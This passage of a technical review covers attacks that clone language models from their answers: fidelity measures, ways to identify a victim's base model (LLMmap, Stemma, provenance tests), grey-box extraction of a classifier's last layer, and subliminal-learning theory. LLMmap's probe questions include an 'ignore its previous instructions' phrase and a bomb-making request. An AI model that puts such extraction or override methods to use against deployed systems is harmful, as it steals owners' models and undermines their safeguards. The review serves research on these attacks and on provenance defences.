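On tasks with only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the share of repeated mistakes can be calculated exactly. In Krishna and colleagues' yes-or-no task (BoolQ), the clone trained with 9,427 queries repeated 62% of the victim's mistakes, and the clone trained with 50 times as many repeated 75%. The task score rose by 5.9 points and agreement by 12.2, from 72.5% to 84.7%. The extra queries evidently taught the clone a good deal about how this victim answers, as well as making it better at the task. Task score and agreement can also move in opposite directions.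 Hiding the victim's probabilities slightly lowered the BoolQ clone's task score but raised its agreement by 0.5 points, though differences this small could be chance.

In an experiment on photographs, Jagielski and colleagues found that a model can agree closely with a victim without copying it. The victim had been trained on a billion Instagram images. A smaller network trained only on a public dataset with its ordinary labels already had a fidelity of 93.93%, on a measure that considers each model's five most likely labels. Training the same network on the victim's outputs instead raised this to 94.64%, so the attack added only 0.71 points. Without the first figure, a reader might credit the attack with nearly all of the agreement.

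Stanton and colleagues propose a control for this problem. The researcher trains one copy from the victim and another, in the same way, from a different, independently trained model. If the second copy agrees with the victim as often as the first, the agreement comes from general skill. Few cloning experiments on language models include such a control. For a similar purpose, the Model Leeching study compared its clones with models trained on human answers, and the clones were only modestly more similar to ChatGPT.

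### How closely a retrained victim matches itself

Even the victim's owner could not reproduce the model exactly by training it again. A number called the random seed controls the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed produces a model that gets nearly the same task score but answers some questions differently. The agreement between such models is a useful standard for judging a clone, because the clone's maker usually knows less about the victim than its owner does.

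Krishna and colleagues trained five victims with different random seeds on the question-answering task SQuAD. The victims agreed with one another at an F1 of 96.9 on their training questions and 90.4 on real test questions. The clone trained on Wikipedia-based queries agreed with its victim at an F1 of 86.6 on the test questions, which is 13.4 points below perfect agreement but only 3.8 points below the agreement among the five victims.

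On unnatural questions, retraining reproduces the victim less closely than cloning does. On new Wikipedia-based queries, the clone trained on such queries agreed with its victim at 59.2, still far from functional equivalence, compared with 53.0 among the five retrained victims. On nonsense queries, the figures were 50.5 and 41.2. A retrained victim has the right base and training data but, unlike the clone, has not been trained on thousands of the original's answers. Agreement among retrained victims is therefore a rough ceiling for a clone on ordinary questions, where the training data largely determines the answers, but not on questions where the seed matters more.

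Agreement between models fine-tuned with different random seeds varies greatly between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On average, two of the resulting models agreed on 98.1% of film reviews, 94.8% of BoolQ questions and 76.2% of questions in MultiRC, which tests reading comprehension. On COPA, which asks for the more likely of two causes or effects, they agreed on 67.6%. That is not far above the 61% or so expected if their errors were independent, given their average accuracy of 73.2%. A clone that agrees with its victim on three quarters of the questions has therefore done poorly on film reviews, but on COPA it has matched the victim more closely than retraining with a new seed would on average.

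Jagielski and colleagues tested how far an attacker could reduce this randomness. They trained copies of a small classifier of clothing images and controlled both the random weights at the start of training and the order of the examples. Matching both to the victim's raised fidelity from 93.4% to 93.7% on ordinary test images, from 67.1% to 73.6% on images altered to fool the victim, and from 60.2% to 65.7% on random noise. Even with both matched, the copies were imperfect because calculations on a graphics processor can differ slightly from run to run. Matching only the starting weights did not improve fidelity on any of the three. However, these weights were random numbers, while a pre-trained base contains most of what a language model has learned, so this result is little evidence of the value of having the victim's base.

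*Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, by Xiao, Hu and colleagues, reports a similar limit for an image classifier. Even when the attacker had the victim's architecture, initial weights, training data and optimiser settings, the copy matched the victim on only 94.25% of test images.

But the limit depends partly on how the attacker trains. On clothing images, Xiao and colleagues raised the fidelity of an existing attack from 71.5% to 96.5% without using more queries. They used some of the queries to estimate the victim's weights, started the copy from those estimates, made it five times as wide as the victim, and trained it further at the end. The extra width alone raised fidelity to 92.5%, and the estimated starting weights alone raised it to 78.0%. The attack was allowed ten million queries and the victim was very small, so these results don't show what is practical against a language model.

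Stanton and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the training process. Given enough examples, a tiny network learned to match another's predictions on more than 99% of handwritten characters. A larger network, trained to copy one of the same size and design, agreed with it far less often on a harder set of photographs. The copy had enough capacity to match the original, but training didn't produce a match even on the training examples. More queries alone may therefore not be enough to make a large clone agree with its victim.

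### Measuring closeness in free text

Counting identical answers works when the model chooses from a short list. But two free-text replies can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence, so a good clone of a chat model would score near zero on exact matching. Researchers therefore use a similarity score or compare the two models' probabilities.

BERTScore, the similarity score in Liu and colleagues' comparison, uses another language model to turn each token into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If the clone's reply has vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and the victim's has $b_1,\dots,b_n$, all of length 1, the score combines

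$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\, a_i \cdot b_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\, a_i \cdot b_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is low if the clone adds material that the victim's reply lacks, and $R$ is low if it leaves material out. Liu and colleagues report $F$ rescaled to $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the typical score of unrelated texts, so a fidelity of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of the replies match.

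BERTScore can miss a small edit that changes the meaning. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" share almost all their tokens and can score highly, although one dose is ten times the other. But a bare "Paris" scores poorly against a paragraph explaining that the capital of France is Paris, even though both give the same answer.

Comparing the models' probabilities avoids the problem of wording. Stanton and colleagues average the KL divergence, which also serves as a training loss, over held-out inputs. This measure can detect differences in probability that comparing answers misses. Suppose the victim gives "yes" a probability of 51% and the clone gives it 99%. Both answer "yes", but the divergence is 1.57. If the clone gives "yes" 49% instead, the answers differ, but the divergence is below 0.001.

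Calculating this measure requires the victim's probabilities, so researchers mainly use it when they run the victim themselves. For long replies, the usual calculation also compares the two models after the same preceding words, but in use each model continues its own text, so a small early difference can lead to very different replies.

Two models can also reach the same final answer through different reasoning. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, common sense and instruction following. They measured how often the student and the original agreed on final answers and, separately, how many short word sequences their written reasoning shared. Distillation usually made the student's reasoning more like the original's, but students with more similar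 reasoning did not perform noticeably better. On six sets of maths problems, the rank correlations between reasoning similarity and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none was statistically significant.

For final answers, the correlations were mostly weak too, but on one set of arithmetic problems the correlation was −0.63. When discussing their other correlations, Ramesh and colleagues describe performance as the improvement from distillation, not the final score. If the same holds here, students that already agreed with the original may have had less to gain, which is a simpler explanation than agreement with a good model making them worse.

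### Six attacks on the same victim

Liu and colleagues also compared six attacks at 1,000 queries each, again training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the answers of the 70-billion-parameter one. The questions came from a pool of 100,000, 80% of them messages people had sent to chatbots and the rest from eleven public datasets on subjects such as mathematics and science. SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD used the same 1,000 questions and the same victim answers. Model Leeching put questions from the pool into its own templates, and QEDKS started with three questions and generated the other 997.

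The measures are the same as in their query-budget experiment. The task score is based on six tests, including MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Attack | Average task score (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12 | 58.47 | 85.06 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10 | 58.64 | 84.84 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
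| Model Leeching | 61.05 | 63.35 | 77.48 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10 | 58.52 | 84.08 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41 | 46.40 | 84.46 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80 | 35.10 | 86.05 | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Model Leeching scored about two points higher than QEDKS on the tests, but its fidelity was 0.073, compared with 0.349 for QEDKS. Both used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, so these differences probably come from their questions and from the fact that Model Leeching uses only the answers, while QEDKS keeps the whole replies.

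The test format helps explain this gap. In five of the six tests, the clone writes nothing, and a program checks which of the listed options the clone gives the highest probability. Only GSM8K requires a written solution, and there Model Leeching had the lowest score of the six, perhaps because its clone had learned to leave out the intermediate steps. A single test can also be misleading. GAD had the best GSM8K score, although more than half of the four-token sequences in its replies to the open-ended prompts were repeats.

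The comparison used QEDKS without the step that picks the questions on which the clone is least confident, so the full method might do better.

Model Leeching's low fidelity also doesn't show that its clone would choose different answers from the victim. Liu and colleagues' attack results leave out the victim's scores on the six tests and the share of questions on which the victim and clone chose the same option. The Model Leeching clone could agree with the victim on multiple-choice questions as often as the QEDKS clone does and still score far lower on BERTScore because its replies are short.

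## What counts as knowing the base, and how an outsider can identify it

A family name such as "Llama 3.1" covers several possible bases. Meta released the family in several sizes, each as a raw pre-trained model and as an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests. The correct base is the one checkpoint that the victim's developer fine-tuned.

### Degrees of match

The table lists the models a clone could start from, ordered from the closest match to the most distant, and what each shares with the victim's base.

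| Clone's starting model | Weights | Architecture | Tokenizer | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint | Identical | Same | Same | Same |
| Another checkpoint of the same training run | Related, since one grew out of the other | Same | Same | Same source, but one has seen more of it |
| Another size in the same family | Usually unrelated | Similar design, different dimensions | Usually the same | Largely the same |
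| Same architecture, other initial weights | Unrelated | Same | May differ | May differ |
| An unrelated model | Unrelated | Different | Usually different | Some overlap, mostly public web text |

A clone can have the victim's architecture and still start from very different weights. In *Decepticon*, Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues compared the weights of fine-tuned models such as BERT with those of pre-trained models of the same architecture. Almost half of a fine-tuned model's weights were within 0.002 of the corresponding weights in its own base. Fewer than 3% were that close to those of a different pre-trained model, and the gaps were generally at least 20 times larger.

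Similarity in behaviour matches the table less closely. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 50 simple questions, such as where the sun rises. For each question, it searched for a nonsense prefix that made one public model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "north". It then put the same prefixed questions to other models and counted how often they gave the chosen answer. With prefixes made for Llama-2-7b, eight models fine-tuned from it each gave the chosen answer to between 18% and 58% of the questions. The larger Llama-2-13b did so for 10%, and no unrelated model did so for more than 4%.

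Mistral-7B-v0.2 was the closest match on prefixes made for Mistral-7B-v0.1, at 70%, while the eight models fine-tuned from v0.1 reached only 14% to 32%. Jin and colleagues treat v0.2 as related to v0.1 but separately trained, and suspect that similar data and training explain its score. The score would also be consistent with Mistral having made v0.2 by training v0.1 further, and an outsider can't tell from this test which happened.

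### Victims with a complicated history

Some victims have more than one plausible base. Starling-LM-7B-alpha was fine-tuned from OpenChat 3.5, which was itself fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1. Strictly, the correct base is OpenChat 3.5, because its weights already include the first round of fine-tuning. But Starling gave the chosen wrong answer to 20% of the Mistral questions, which is within the range of the other Mistral derivatives. An attacker with only that result could correctly trace Starling to Mistral and still miss OpenChat 3.5, the better starting point.

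A merged model, made by combining the weights of several models, has no single correct base. Suppose a developer averages two fine-tuned versions of the same base $W_0$, whose weights are $W_0 + \Delta_1$ and $W_0 + \Delta_2$. The result is

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

If the two sets of changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions, the merged model is exactly as far from $W_0$ as from either parent. With three or more such parents, the merged model is closer to $W_0$ than to any parent. An attacker who can't identify the parents therefore loses little by starting from $W_0$, their common ancestor, at least when the merge is a plain average.

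If the developer started from an instruction-tuned model and the attacker has only the raw one, the clone lacks a round of training that may have been extensive. Of the eight Llama-2-7b derivatives that Jin and colleagues tested, Meta's own chat version had the lowest score, at 18%, and Mistral's official instruction-tuned model was also the lowest in its group. They suggest that the original developers have the resources for much heavier fine-tuning than anyone else. Still, much of the raw model's behavior survives instruction tuning. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) found that the raw Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version preferred the same option on 32 of 40 random multiple-choice questions, compared with 21 for the raw model and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B.

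The base may have learned from another model's answers. For example, one public checkpoint is called mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b. For a victim built on it, the correct base is this distilled checkpoint, and the next best is the Mistral model that supplied its weights. Starting the clone from the teacher would be a different kind of match, because the teacher passed on behaviour but no weights. Zhang and colleagues likewise group distilled models with the model whose weights they inherited.

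Knowing a model's base can reveal little about the model if it has since had heavy further training. According to Jin and colleagues, CodeLlama was reputedly made by training Llama 2 on more than 500 billion further tokens, whereas GPT-3's entire training used about 300 billion. CodeLlama gave the chosen wrong answer to 6% of the Llama-2-7b questions, barely more than the 4% for the closest unrelated models.

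### Disclosure, licences and asking the model

The simplest way to learn a victim's base is to read the victim's documentation. Developers who publish fine-tuned models often name the base, and a licence may oblige them to. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) cites Meta's terms, which require products that use its models to carry the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". But a company can ignore such terms, claim to have trained a fine-tuned model from scratch, or leave the base unnamed, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2.

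Asking the model directly is unreliable. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that few models could identify themselves, and those that could usually gave only their model family. Others gave a wrong name. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. Pasquini and colleagues say this usually happens because a model was trained on text from other companies' models. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a customer's message.

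### Identifying a model with LLMmap

LLMmap, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, identifies a model from the way it answers a few unusual questions:

1. The attacker sends eight fixed questions. They ask who created the model, which model it is, how large its training dataset is and when its data ends. The others ask for bomb-making instructions, raise climate change and the 9/11 attacks, and greet the model in a mixture of French, English and Spanish. Three of the eight also tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, which reduces the influence of the system prompt.
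2. A text-embedding model turns each question and each reply into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. A small neural network combines the eight pairs of vectors into one signature of 384 numbers.
4. The program measures the cosine similarity between this signature and the stored signature of every known model, and returns the closest.

To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues collected replies from 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and other conditions. The network learned to produce similar signatures for two sets of replies when the same model had written both, and different signatures otherwise. Adding a new model to the database therefore doesn't require retraining the network.

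On system prompts the network had not seen, this version identified the right model 91% of the time. A version that could only choose among the 42 training models reached 95.3%. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of the network's training but put its signature in the database, accuracy averaged 81%.

These figures measure how well LLMmap recognises a model that is already in its database. A cloner's victim is usually a privately fine-tuned model that isn't in the database, and the cloner hopes that the closest entry is the victim's base. Pasquini and colleagues made a first test of this by comparing the signature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of five models fine-tuned from it. One was for medicine, one for using software tools, one for logic puzzles and one for general use. Fine-tuning had removed the fifth model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

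The fifth stayed closest to the base, since most of its answers had hardly changed. The medical model, UltraMedical, was furthest from it. Its answers named OpenAI as its developer, and its refusals were worded differently. The experiment measured only distances from the base, so it doesn't show how often LLMmap would have picked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from its database.

An owner can make identification harder but probably can't prevent it. Replacing the replies to two of LLMmap's most useful kinds of question cut its accuracy by more than half, but Pasquini and colleagues largely recovered it by switching to other questions. Even 30 ordinary requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, were enough to reach about 90% accuracy.

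### Tests that look for the base of a fine-tuned model

Later tests address the cloner's problem more directly, although they were mostly designed for model owners who suspect unlicensed reuse. A cloner can run the same tests with downloaded public models as the candidate bases and the victim model as the suspect.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare next tokens. The tester sends $T$ random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, to the victim and to each candidate base $f$. The similarity is the share of prompts on which both give the same token:

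$$\mu_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = f_{\text{victim}}(x_j)\big]$$

The tester takes the candidate with the highest $\mu_f$ and checks whether it beats every other candidate and a set of unrelated control models by more than chance would explain. In two collections of public models, the true parent had the highest similarity in 93% and 89% of cases. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were right. All these models had at most 4 billion parameters.

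A significant result shows only that one model is more similar than the other candidates. If the true base is not among them, a close relative may score highest instead. When Nikolić and colleagues used more prompts, their test began to detect similarities between models with no common ancestry. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

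Stemma, a test by Zhang and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by using unusual mistakes. The tester starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps those on which the candidate base ranks the same wrong answer first whatever the order of the options, while an unrelated model rarely does. The tester then gives the victim the best 40 questions, each with its options in four different orders, and counts how often it makes the same mistake. The test requires the candidate's probabilities but only text from the victim, so it suits an attacker who has downloaded the base.

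Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including adapters, merges and distilled versions. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the unrelated ones. At a 1% error rate, an attacker who checked 100 unrelated candidates should expect about one false match.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark, LeaFBench, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as 149 variants of seven foundation models, covering fine-tuning, merging, distillation and changes to the system prompt. SetPrint misspells a few words in a question and compares how the two models' replies change. ZeroPrint, the method proposed in *Reading Between the Lines*, also compares how replies change when a question is altered.

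The table below gives each test's detection rate when at most 1% of unrelated pairs produce a false match. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random related pair above a random unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Benchmark | AUC | Related pairs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | Zhang and colleagues' 56 models | 0.967 | 87.8% |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | Same | 0.556 | 19.4% |
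| ZeroPrint | Same | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| LLMmap | Same | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| SetPrint | LeaFBench | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | LeaFBench | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| LLMmap | LeaFBench | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| REEF, which reads the model's internals | LeaFBench | 0.896 | 63.4% |

Stemma's large lead comes from its designers' own comparison, and nobody has yet run Stemma on LeaFBench. Part of the lead comes from prompt format. A chat product wraps each message in a template, whereas a raw pre-trained model receives plain text. When Zhang and colleagues used raw models as the candidates, LLMmap's AUC was 0.480, no better than guessing, but it reached 0.851 with instruction-tuned candidates. Nikolić and colleagues' test rose from 0.556 to 0.988 when every model received plain text, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. An outsider usually can't remove the victim's template, so with these older tests it is better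 to try instruction-tuned candidates first.

Even a correct match may not identify the checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same group, and each group contains a raw model, its instruction-tuned version and six other variants. A positive result can therefore show that the developer fine-tuned some version of Qwen-2.5-7B, but not which one.

Al Rafi and colleagues used hardware traces instead, identifying a victim's pre-trained model from the timing of operations on its graphics processor.

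### How far fine-tuning weakens the signal

Jin and colleagues tracked the decline by repeating their test while fine-tuning Llama-2-7b on up to 240,000 examples. The share of chosen wrong answers fell from 96% to 62% after 800 examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000, and the lowest share was 24%, six times the highest for an unrelated model. They chose a high learning rate to change the model as much as possible, so a typical small fine-tuning job might weaken the signal less. More extensive training can push the signal lower still, as it did in Meta's official chat version and CodeLlama.

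Kuditipudi and colleagues found a trace that survives fine-tuning unusually well. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. If the order of the training examples is on record, a tester can check whether the suspect model gives higher probability to the later ones:

$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)\},\, \{t_i\}\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the position of example $x_i$ in the base's training, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The developer shuffled the examples, so a model with no connection to that training run should show no correlation beyond chance. The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. In all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

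This test can also separate models that similarity tests might confuse. Pythia-6.9b and pythia-6.9b-deduped share an architecture and were trained on the same text, except that duplicates were removed for the second. Only the deduped model showed a significant correlation with its own training order. But an attacker can use the test only if the developer has published the base's training order. The attacker also needs the victim's token probabilities, or enough queries to estimate them. For most commercial victims, at least one of these requirements won't be met.

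### Is it realistic to assume that the attacker knows the base?

Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the base, on the grounds that different bases perform distinctively, but they don't test whether an attacker could identify one. This would be harder in their setting than with a chatbot, because the attacker receives only a category for each text, so most of LLMmap's questions would reveal very little. None of the behavioural tests described above has been shown to work on a classifier with a fixed set of labels. But the three bases in their experiments differ greatly in size, so they should be easier to tell apart than two versions of Llama 3.1.

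The assumption that an attacker knows the base is more realistic for a lightly fine-tuned chat model with a well-known public base, even if the owner doesn't disclose it, and less realistic after heavy further training. In both cases, the evidence that an outsider can identify the victim's lineage is stronger than the evidence that they can identify the exact checkpoint. Experiments that start the clone from the victim's own base therefore represent a well-informed attacker. An attacker who relies on behavioural tests may have to start from a closely related model instead.

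A wrong guess may do little harm, however, if the attacker has narrowed the base down to two or three candidates. The attacker can train a clone from each on the same stored answers and keep the one that agrees best with the victim on held-out questions. This takes more computation but no additional training queries.

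## Why starting from the victim's own base should help

The argument for starting a clone from the victim's own base has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only a little.
2. A clone that starts from the victim's base therefore starts close to the victim.
3. Training on the victim's answers moves the clone closer still.
4. Models with nearly the same weights behave alike, so the clone should also agree with the victim on questions the attacker never asked.

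An attacker can also train a different base model to reproduce the collected answers. But on other inputs, that clone should agree with the victim only about as often as two competent models usually do. The argument for starting from the victim's own base holds exactly only when the owner leaves that public base unchanged, and it weakens as fine-tuning changes more of the model.

### A public encoder with a private last layer

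In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) first attacked text classifiers whose owner leaves a public model such as BERT unchanged and trains only the last layer. The attacker can run the public part, called the encoder, to compute the vector that the victim's last layer receives.

For class $i$, that layer computes the score $a_i \cdot y + b_i$ from the vector $y$. The API usually returns probabilities instead of scores, but the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores:

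$$\log p_2 - \log p_1 = (a_2 - a_1)\cdot y + (b_2 - b_1)$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the classes are negative (1) and positive (2). Write $w = a_2 - a_1$ and $c = b_2 - b_1$. There are three unknowns, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$, so three queries are enough:

| Vector from the public encoder | Victim's probability of "positive" | $\log(p_2/p_1)$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50.0% | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 + c = 0$ |
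| (2, 1) | 88.1% | 2 | $2w_1 + w_2 + c = 2$ |
| (1, 2) | 26.9% | −1 | $w_1 + 2w_2 + c = -1$ |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, and then $c = -1$. For a new text with the vector (3, 2), the attacker computes $6 - 2 - 1 = 3$, which is a 95.3% probability of "positive", the same figure the victim would return. The attacker has learned only the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$, but the probabilities depend only on that difference.

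BERT-base produces vectors of 768 numbers, so the attack needs at least 769 queries. With that many, Zanella-Béguelin's team made a copy of a film-review classifier that agreed with the original 100% of the time. For the three-way inference task (MNLI), full agreement took about 1,500 queries, twice the vector's length. The attacker can use ordinary texts from the task instead of designing special ones.

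But these victims were poor classifiers. With a frozen encoder, the BERT-base victims were right on 75% of film reviews and 43% of MNLI questions, where guessing would give 33%. When the owner fine-tuned the encoder as well, accuracy rose to 91% and 83%. At least with BERT, an owner has a strong reason to fine-tune the base.

### When the owner fine-tunes the encoder too

With a fine-tuned encoder, the equations hold only approximately. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues repeated the attack on victims whose encoders they had trained at increasingly high learning rates. Agreement fell from 100% as the rate rose. At the highest rate, the attack on BERT-base reached 83% agreement on film reviews with 1,821 queries, but only 44% on MNLI with 3,456 queries.

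The attacker can still use the public encoder as the clone's starting point. In the team's hybrid attack, the attacker first fine-tunes this encoder on the victim's probabilities, as in ordinary cloning, which should bring the clone's vectors closer to the victim's. The attacker then solves the linear equations again with the new vectors and replaces the clone's last layer with the solution. This second stage reuses the stored answers, so it needs no more queries.

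The team compared the hybrid attack with ordinary cloning on 18 combinations of model and task, using a tenth as many queries as the victim had training examples. The hybrid's task score was at least as high as ordinary cloning's in 17 combinations, and its agreement was at least as high in 15. The gains were small, at most about 3 points in task score and 4 in agreement. With one or two thousand queries, ordinary cloning was usually better. For BERT-base on film reviews, an ordinary clone reached 91.6% agreement with 1,536 Wikipedia queries, more than the equations alone had achieved with 1,821 queries in the earlier test.

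Most of the attacker's remaining advantage therefore seems to come from ordinary training. Every clone in these experiments started from the victim's own base, so the results don't show how much worse another base would have been.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Fine-tuning on small tasks moves the weights very little. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on eight language tasks and measured the angular distance between its weights before and after. The distances ranged from 0.001 to 0.027, on a scale where unrelated weights are 0.5 apart. They were larger for tasks that needed more training steps.

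The stages of further training that chat models go through change the weights by very different amounts. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the change at each stage as a fraction of the overall size of the weights, mostly in open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning changed the weights by roughly 0.1% or less. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed them by about 15%, and long stretches of pre-training by about 37%.

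"Only a little" is therefore a fair description of a lightly customised model. It is doubtful for a model with large-scale supervised training, and even more doubtful for a victim like Composer 2, whose developer continued pre-training the base on a large body of code.

A small change in weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. Shiromani measured how far each update shifted the model's next-token probabilities, compared with random weight changes of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning shifted them about five times as much as a random change, and preference optimisation shifted them 378 to 22,570 times as much.

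A clone can therefore start with weights very close to the victim's and still answer quite differently. Starting from the correct base shortens the distance training has to cover, but the attacker's training still has to move the weights in the right direction.

### The direction of the clone's first step

In the paper that introduced the term "subliminal learning", Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) proved that the first step goes in roughly the right direction. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate the core of the proof in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, and it needs only a little calculus.

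Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base and $d$ the change made by the owner's fine-tuning, so that the victim's weights are $\theta_0 + d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of all the numbers that a model with weights $\theta$ returns for the attacker's questions. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how quickly each of these numbers changes as each weight changes, starting from $\theta_0$. If $d$ is small, then

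$$f(\theta_0 + d) - f(\theta_0) \approx J d$$

The clone starts at $\theta_0$. Suppose its loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the victim's. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes its weights by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top \big(f(\theta_0 + d) - f(\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta\, J^\top J d$$

To see whether this step goes towards the victim, take its inner product with $d$:

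$$d^\top \Delta \approx \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the victim. If fine-tuning changed the answers at all, $Jd$ is not zero, and a small enough step brings the clone's weights closer to the victim's.

If $d$ was a single gradient step on the owner's training objective, then to a first approximation the clone's step cannot make the clone worse on that objective, even if the attacker's questions have nothing to do with the owner's data. This is how a clone could pick up behaviour the attacker never asked about.

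The proof depends on several conditions:

- **Identical starting weights.** If the bases differ, the gap between the two models' outputs also includes every difference between the bases, and the step need not have any relation to $d$. The proof then gives no guarantee, though it doesn't rule out that the clone will pick up the same behaviour.
- **A small change to the victim.** $J$ describes the model near $\theta_0$ and becomes inaccurate further away.
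- **A single small step of plain gradient descent.** Attackers usually take hundreds or thousands of steps, often with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the step for each weight separately.
- **Numerical outputs.** If the victim samples its text from its probabilities, a similar result holds on average. It does not hold in general if the victim always returns its most likely token.

### Closer weights can still give worse answers

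Even when all these conditions hold, the proof doesn't establish that the clone will agree with the victim on new questions. For example, suppose a model has two weights, fine-tuning changed them by $d = (0.3, 0.1)$, and the attacker asks a single question, whose output is the first weight plus twice the second. Fine-tuning raised this output by 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the clone's first step is $(0.1, 0.2)$, which also raises the output by 0.5. The clone now matches the victim exactly on this question, and the distance between their weights has fallen from 0.32 to 0.22.

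Now take a question the attacker did not ask, whose output is the first weight minus twice the second. Fine-tuning raised this output by 0.1, but the clone's step lowered it by 0.3. The gap between clone and victim on this question grew from 0.1 to 0.4, although their weights are closer than before.

If the attacker had asked both questions, the two answers would have determined both weights, just as the three queries determined the last layer in the earlier example. But a real attacker may have only a few thousand answers and a clone with billions of weights. Many different changes to the weights would produce the same answers, and the attacker cannot tell which the owner made.

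Zhang and Chen tested how much of a hidden change passes from a teacher to a student. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. They then made a teacher from each network by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. A student started from the same original weights and learned to match the teacher's outputs on digits alone.

In the narrowest ordinary network tested, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. The proportion was lower in wider ordinary networks and close to zero in convolutional networks, a standard design for images. All the students had the correct base, but whether they picked up the swap depended on how much of it affected the digit outputs.

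### From the first step to full training

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the direction of the first step persists through training. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of pure noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%.

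On about 78% of the training steps, the student's update also pointed towards better digit recognition. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%.

The student learned to match the spare outputs as well as before. In cloning, therefore, two students can fit the collected answers equally well even though only one has the teacher's other abilities. An attacker could not tell them apart by their training loss.

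Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analysed the same kind of network mathematically. The spare outputs reveal changes in the layers they share with the digit outputs, and the number of spare outputs limits how much they can reveal. The guarantee of a non-negative effect holds in full only if the teacher and student each take one step. Over many steps, part of it still holds, but other terms appear that can move the student in other directions.

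The size of the teacher's change also matters. In Zhang and Chen's tests with spare outputs, students did better as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, because a larger change produced a clearer signal. Beyond a certain distance they did worse, because the approximation no longer held and students could match the visible outputs by changing their weights in ways unrelated to what the teacher had learned.

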